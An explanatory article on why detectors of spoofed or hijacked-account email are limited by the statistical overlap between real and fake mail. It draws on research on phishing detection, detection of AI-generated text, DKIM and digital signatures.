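The total variation distance measures how much spoofed mail differs from legitimate mail. For any set of emails, such as all those with an unusual header order, we can compare the share of spoofed mail that falls into the set with the share of legitimate mail that does. The distance is the largest gap between these two shares for any set. It is 0 if both kinds of mail have the same mix of the features the detector uses, and 1 if no spoofed email ever has the same features as a legitimate one.

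Here is a made-up detector that sees only two things about an email from Ana's address.

| What the detector sees | Ana's real emails | Spoofed emails |
|---|---|---|
| Usual header order, usual route | 90% | 70% |
| Usual header order, new route | 6% | 20% |
| New header order, usual route | 3% | 5% |
| New header order, new route | 1% | 5% |

The set with the largest gap consists of the last three rows. It contains 30% of the spoofed emails and 10% of the real ones, so the distance is 0.2. For any detector:

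true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The proof starts with the set of emails that a detector flags. The true-positive rate is the share of spoofed mail that falls in this set, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that does. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the largest gap that any set produces, which is the total variation distance between spoofed and legitimate mail. If the detector makes some choices at random, this bound holds for each possible outcome and therefore for the average.

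At a distance of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the true-positive rate can't exceed 20.01%, so even the best possible detector would catch only about two in ten spoofed emails on average. At a distance of 0, it would catch one in 10,000, the same as the share of real mail it flags.

Detection can also fall far below the limit. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector reaches the limit if it flags everything that is more common in one kind of text than in the other. But this rule also fixes the false-positive rate. In the table, it would flag the emails in the last three rows, which include 10% of Ana's real mail. To lower that rate to 0.01%, the detector could at best flag one in a hundred of the emails in the bottom row, which would catch only 0.05% of the spoofed mail.

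*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same bound to detectors of machine-written text and notes that it holds for any two sources, including a person and a model trained to mimic them. It also derives an upper limit on the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.68 at a distance of 0.2. A detector can catch 90% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 1% only if the distance is at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of text can barely overlap.

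The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so keeping the weights secret doesn't raise the limit. An attacker who can copy Ana's emails perfectly doesn't need the weights. Knowing the features makes copying easier, though, because the distance depends only on the features the detector uses. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector ignores wording doesn't have to write like Ana.

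### What the 48.1% implies

With the same bound, a detector's results give a minimum difference between the fake and real emails it was tested on. Gascon and colleagues' nearest-neighbor classifier caught 48.1% of the known-sender fakes at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Allowing for sampling error, the fakes and the real emails were therefore at least 0.48 apart in the features the classifier used.

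This is a minimum, so a better classifier might have caught more of the same fakes. But it shows that the fakes were far from perfect copies. They were emails that Ana had written to other people, so they presumably differed from her emails to Ben in things like attachments and earlier conversations. An attacker who made them more like her emails to Ben could do more damage. If the distance fell to 0.1, no detector that used these features could catch more than 10.01% of the fakes at the same false-positive rate.

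### What an attacker can't copy

An outsider may be unable to reproduce Ana's delivery route. If all her real emails took a route that no outsider could use, the distance would be 1 and the bound would no longer limit detection.

But real routes can change, for example when Ana travels or her company switches mail providers. Suppose 0.5% of her emails arrive by a route that Ben's server hasn't seen before, while every spoofed email does. The distance is then 0.995. Flagging every new route would catch all the spoofed emails but also 50 of every 10,000 real ones. If the detector can't distinguish Ana's new routes from the attacker's, it can flag only 2% of emails from new routes while keeping the false-positive rate at 0.01%, so it catches only 2% of the spoofed emails. Route evidence is therefore valuable only if real emails almost never arrive by routes that look like the attacker's.

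A spoofed email also has to do harm, and the harmful part often gives it away. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the urgent wording, the link's visible text and the brand name each look normal, and only the mismatch between them exposes the fraud. In a false invoice, the account number has to be the attacker's, but the detector can use this only if it knows which accounts belong to Ana's firm. Even then, a new account number doesn't prove fraud, because real suppliers sometimes change banks.

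Some harmful requests contain nothing false. Stringhini and Thonnard describe an intruder who controls a manager's account and asks an employee to send the latest report, as they had discussed in a meeting. The email has no link or false address. The manager could have written every word of it, and the intruder reads the reply in the manager's mailbox. The harm comes from who sent the request, so even a detector that understood the email perfectly might find nothing wrong.

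Chakraborty and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. If the texts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the distance between collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. By their formula, halving the distance between single texts roughly quadruples the number of texts needed. Pooling texts could help against a campaign that sends thousands of similar emails, but it is much less useful against someone who sends Ben one invoice. Shang and colleagues write that attacks on companies are often small and tailored because the attacker needs only one success.

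### When the account is real

Email from Ana's hijacked account takes her usual route and passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, so the detector has to rely on the email's content, recipients and timing.

Stringhini and Thonnard's IdentityMailer looks for changes in these habits. It caught about 80% of malicious emails when an account's owner had sent 200 emails, and 90% after 1,000. Writing style alone was not enough. For a user with 1,000 sent emails, a version that used only style wrongly challenged 22% of genuine emails, almost three times as many as the full system, partly because many emails are short. An earlier study found that identifying an author reliably takes about 250 words, and 78% of the Enron emails were shorter than that.

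The full system challenged one genuine email in 12 at that stage, so by the bound, the distance between genuine and malicious emails was at least 0.8. The system still blocked 82% of the emails from the most successful imitation, so the distance there was at least about 0.74. Those imitators were far from producing a perfect copy, so the test is weak evidence about what a better imitator could achieve.

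*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon et al., 2019) studied real attacks from hijacked work accounts. Its data covered 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations sent in 2018, including 1,902 known phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts. Of the organizations chosen at random, 14% had at least one such incident within seven months.

Ho and colleagues' detector caught 87.3% of the known attacks that used malicious links, with fewer than four false positives per million emails. That is impressive, but these attackers were conspicuous. The detector uses the number of recipients as a feature, and 95% of the hijacked accounts in the training data had sent phishing to at least 25 people. Only 7% of the attacks used a message tailored to its target. Ho and colleagues don't promise robustness against attackers who try to evade the detector, and an intruder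 who sends one false invoice to one customer avoids its most obvious clue, a large number of recipients.

The 87.3% also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, because the known attacks came from user reports and the team's own detectors. Another 40 reported emails contained a false payment request or a malicious attachment instead of a link, which put them outside the detector's scope.

Ho and colleagues call IdentityMailer's false-positive rate of 1% to 10% "untenable in practice", which is right if each alarm goes to a security team. IdentityMailer's confirmation codes take less work per alarm, but after the first 1,000 emails, an employee who sends 33 emails a day would still have to enter almost three codes a day.

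Attackers have better tools now than in 2018. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) describes criminals who send false invoices from suppliers' hijacked accounts, and notes that language models can word the same pretext in endless ways. For *PiMRef* (2026), Liu, Teoh and colleagues had a language model write 14,672 phishing emails based on 681 people's public profiles. The existing detectors they tested performed poorly on these emails. Their own detector, which compares the claimed sender with the sending domain, caught 86.4% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.81%.

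This result shows how new evidence can increase the distance. The wording may be indistinguishable from a real invitation's, but the combination of claimed sender and domain differs. An email from a hijacked account, however, has the correct combination. Liu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their detector's scope and write that catching them requires other signals, such as the sender's history or checks in the company's workflow.

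The machine-written emails in that test appealed to the recipient's interests and didn't imitate a particular sender's style. Language models have mostly failed when researchers asked them to imitate individual writers. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* argues that better models will reduce the distance, citing experiments in which larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. GPT-2 is an old model, and the paper acknowledges that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate from samples. Still, an intruder in Ana's account has her whole sent folder to train a model on. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested such an attacker.

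Detecting machine-written text wouldn't solve the problem either. Ana may use a language model to write her own emails, so machine-written text in an email from her address isn't good evidence that someone else sent it.

### Why a signature can have a public design

A digital signature remains secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The sending server hashes the message and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who has the algorithm, the public key and thousands of Ana's signed emails still has no practical way to sign a new one. Copying an old signature onto a changed invoice fails because the hash no longer matches.

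Ana's habits offer no such protection, because every email she sends reveals some of them to the recipient, who can reuse them in any new message. Hiding the detector's weights doesn't make the weights work like a secret key, because a good enough copy passes whatever the weights are.

Signatures are consistent with the total variation bound because they add a feature that nearly all of a domain's real mail can have and outsiders can't produce, which pushes the distance toward 1. IdentityMailer's confirmation code works similarly. The detector only determines when a code is required, and the intruder fails because Ana has the device that receives it.

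DKIM applies this kind of signature to email, but the key belongs to the domain, not to Ana. The standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), separates the identity of the signer from that of the apparent author. A valid signature proves only that the signed parts are unchanged and that someone with access to the domain's key signed the message. It isn't meant to give "strong cryptographic proof about authorship or contents".

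| What happens | Valid DKIM signature for example.com? |
|---|---|
| An outsider writes a new email with Ana's address | No |
| Someone changes the account number in a signed part of her invoice | No |
| Someone resends her signed email unchanged to other people | Yes |
| An intruder sends a false invoice from her account | Yes |
| A thief uses the domain's stolen key | Yes |

Crocker and colleagues recommend keeping the key on an outgoing mail server that checks who is submitting each email. This protects the key, but if the server checks only a password, an intruder who has Ana's password can get a valid signature without seeing the key.

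A new version of DKIM would make resending harder. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a working draft from November 2026, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana propose that each server's signature also cover the envelope's sender and recipients. A server that passed on a message would have to add its own signature, so recipients could see that it had handled the message. DKIM2 wouldn't expose an intruder in Ana's account, because the intruder's emails would get the same signatures as hers.

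Crocker and colleagues point to OpenPGP and S/MIME for stronger proof of authorship. These systems can give each person a key. If Ana kept hers on a separate device, a stolen password alone wouldn't be enough to sign as her, but someone who controlled her unlocked computer might still be able to use the key. Few people use these systems. Only 0.88% of the emails in Gascon and colleagues' data had such a signature.

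### Which limits research could ease

There is no general guarantee, partly because real and spoofed mail overlap. Two other obstacles would remain even without this overlap.

One limit is computation. For example, finding the easiest way to evade a tree ensemble is NP-hard. But a detector can be robust even if nobody can prove it, so this limits what a provider can know about its detector more than what the detector can do. Better research could help most here, through faster solvers or detectors that are easier to check, though the answers may be disappointing. When Allagan and colleagues ran an exact search on phishing-website classifiers, they proved that most of the sites were easy to disguise.

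The other obstacle is that counting edits is a poor way to measure a change in meaning. Raising the upper limit on the certified radius would help against an attacker who rewords a fraudulent invoice, but not against one who replaces the account number in a real invoice.

Research could partly ease this problem. A certificate could allow unlimited rewording but treat payment details, links and requests separately. Someone would still have to define which changes preserve the meaning, and a language model used to judge this could itself be open to attack.

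Better classifiers can't remove the limit that comes from overlap, because the proof covers every possible classifier. Research can help only by finding evidence that the attacker can't copy, and that evidence may have to come from outside the email. For example, before paying an invoice with a new account number, Ben could call Ana on a phone number he already has.
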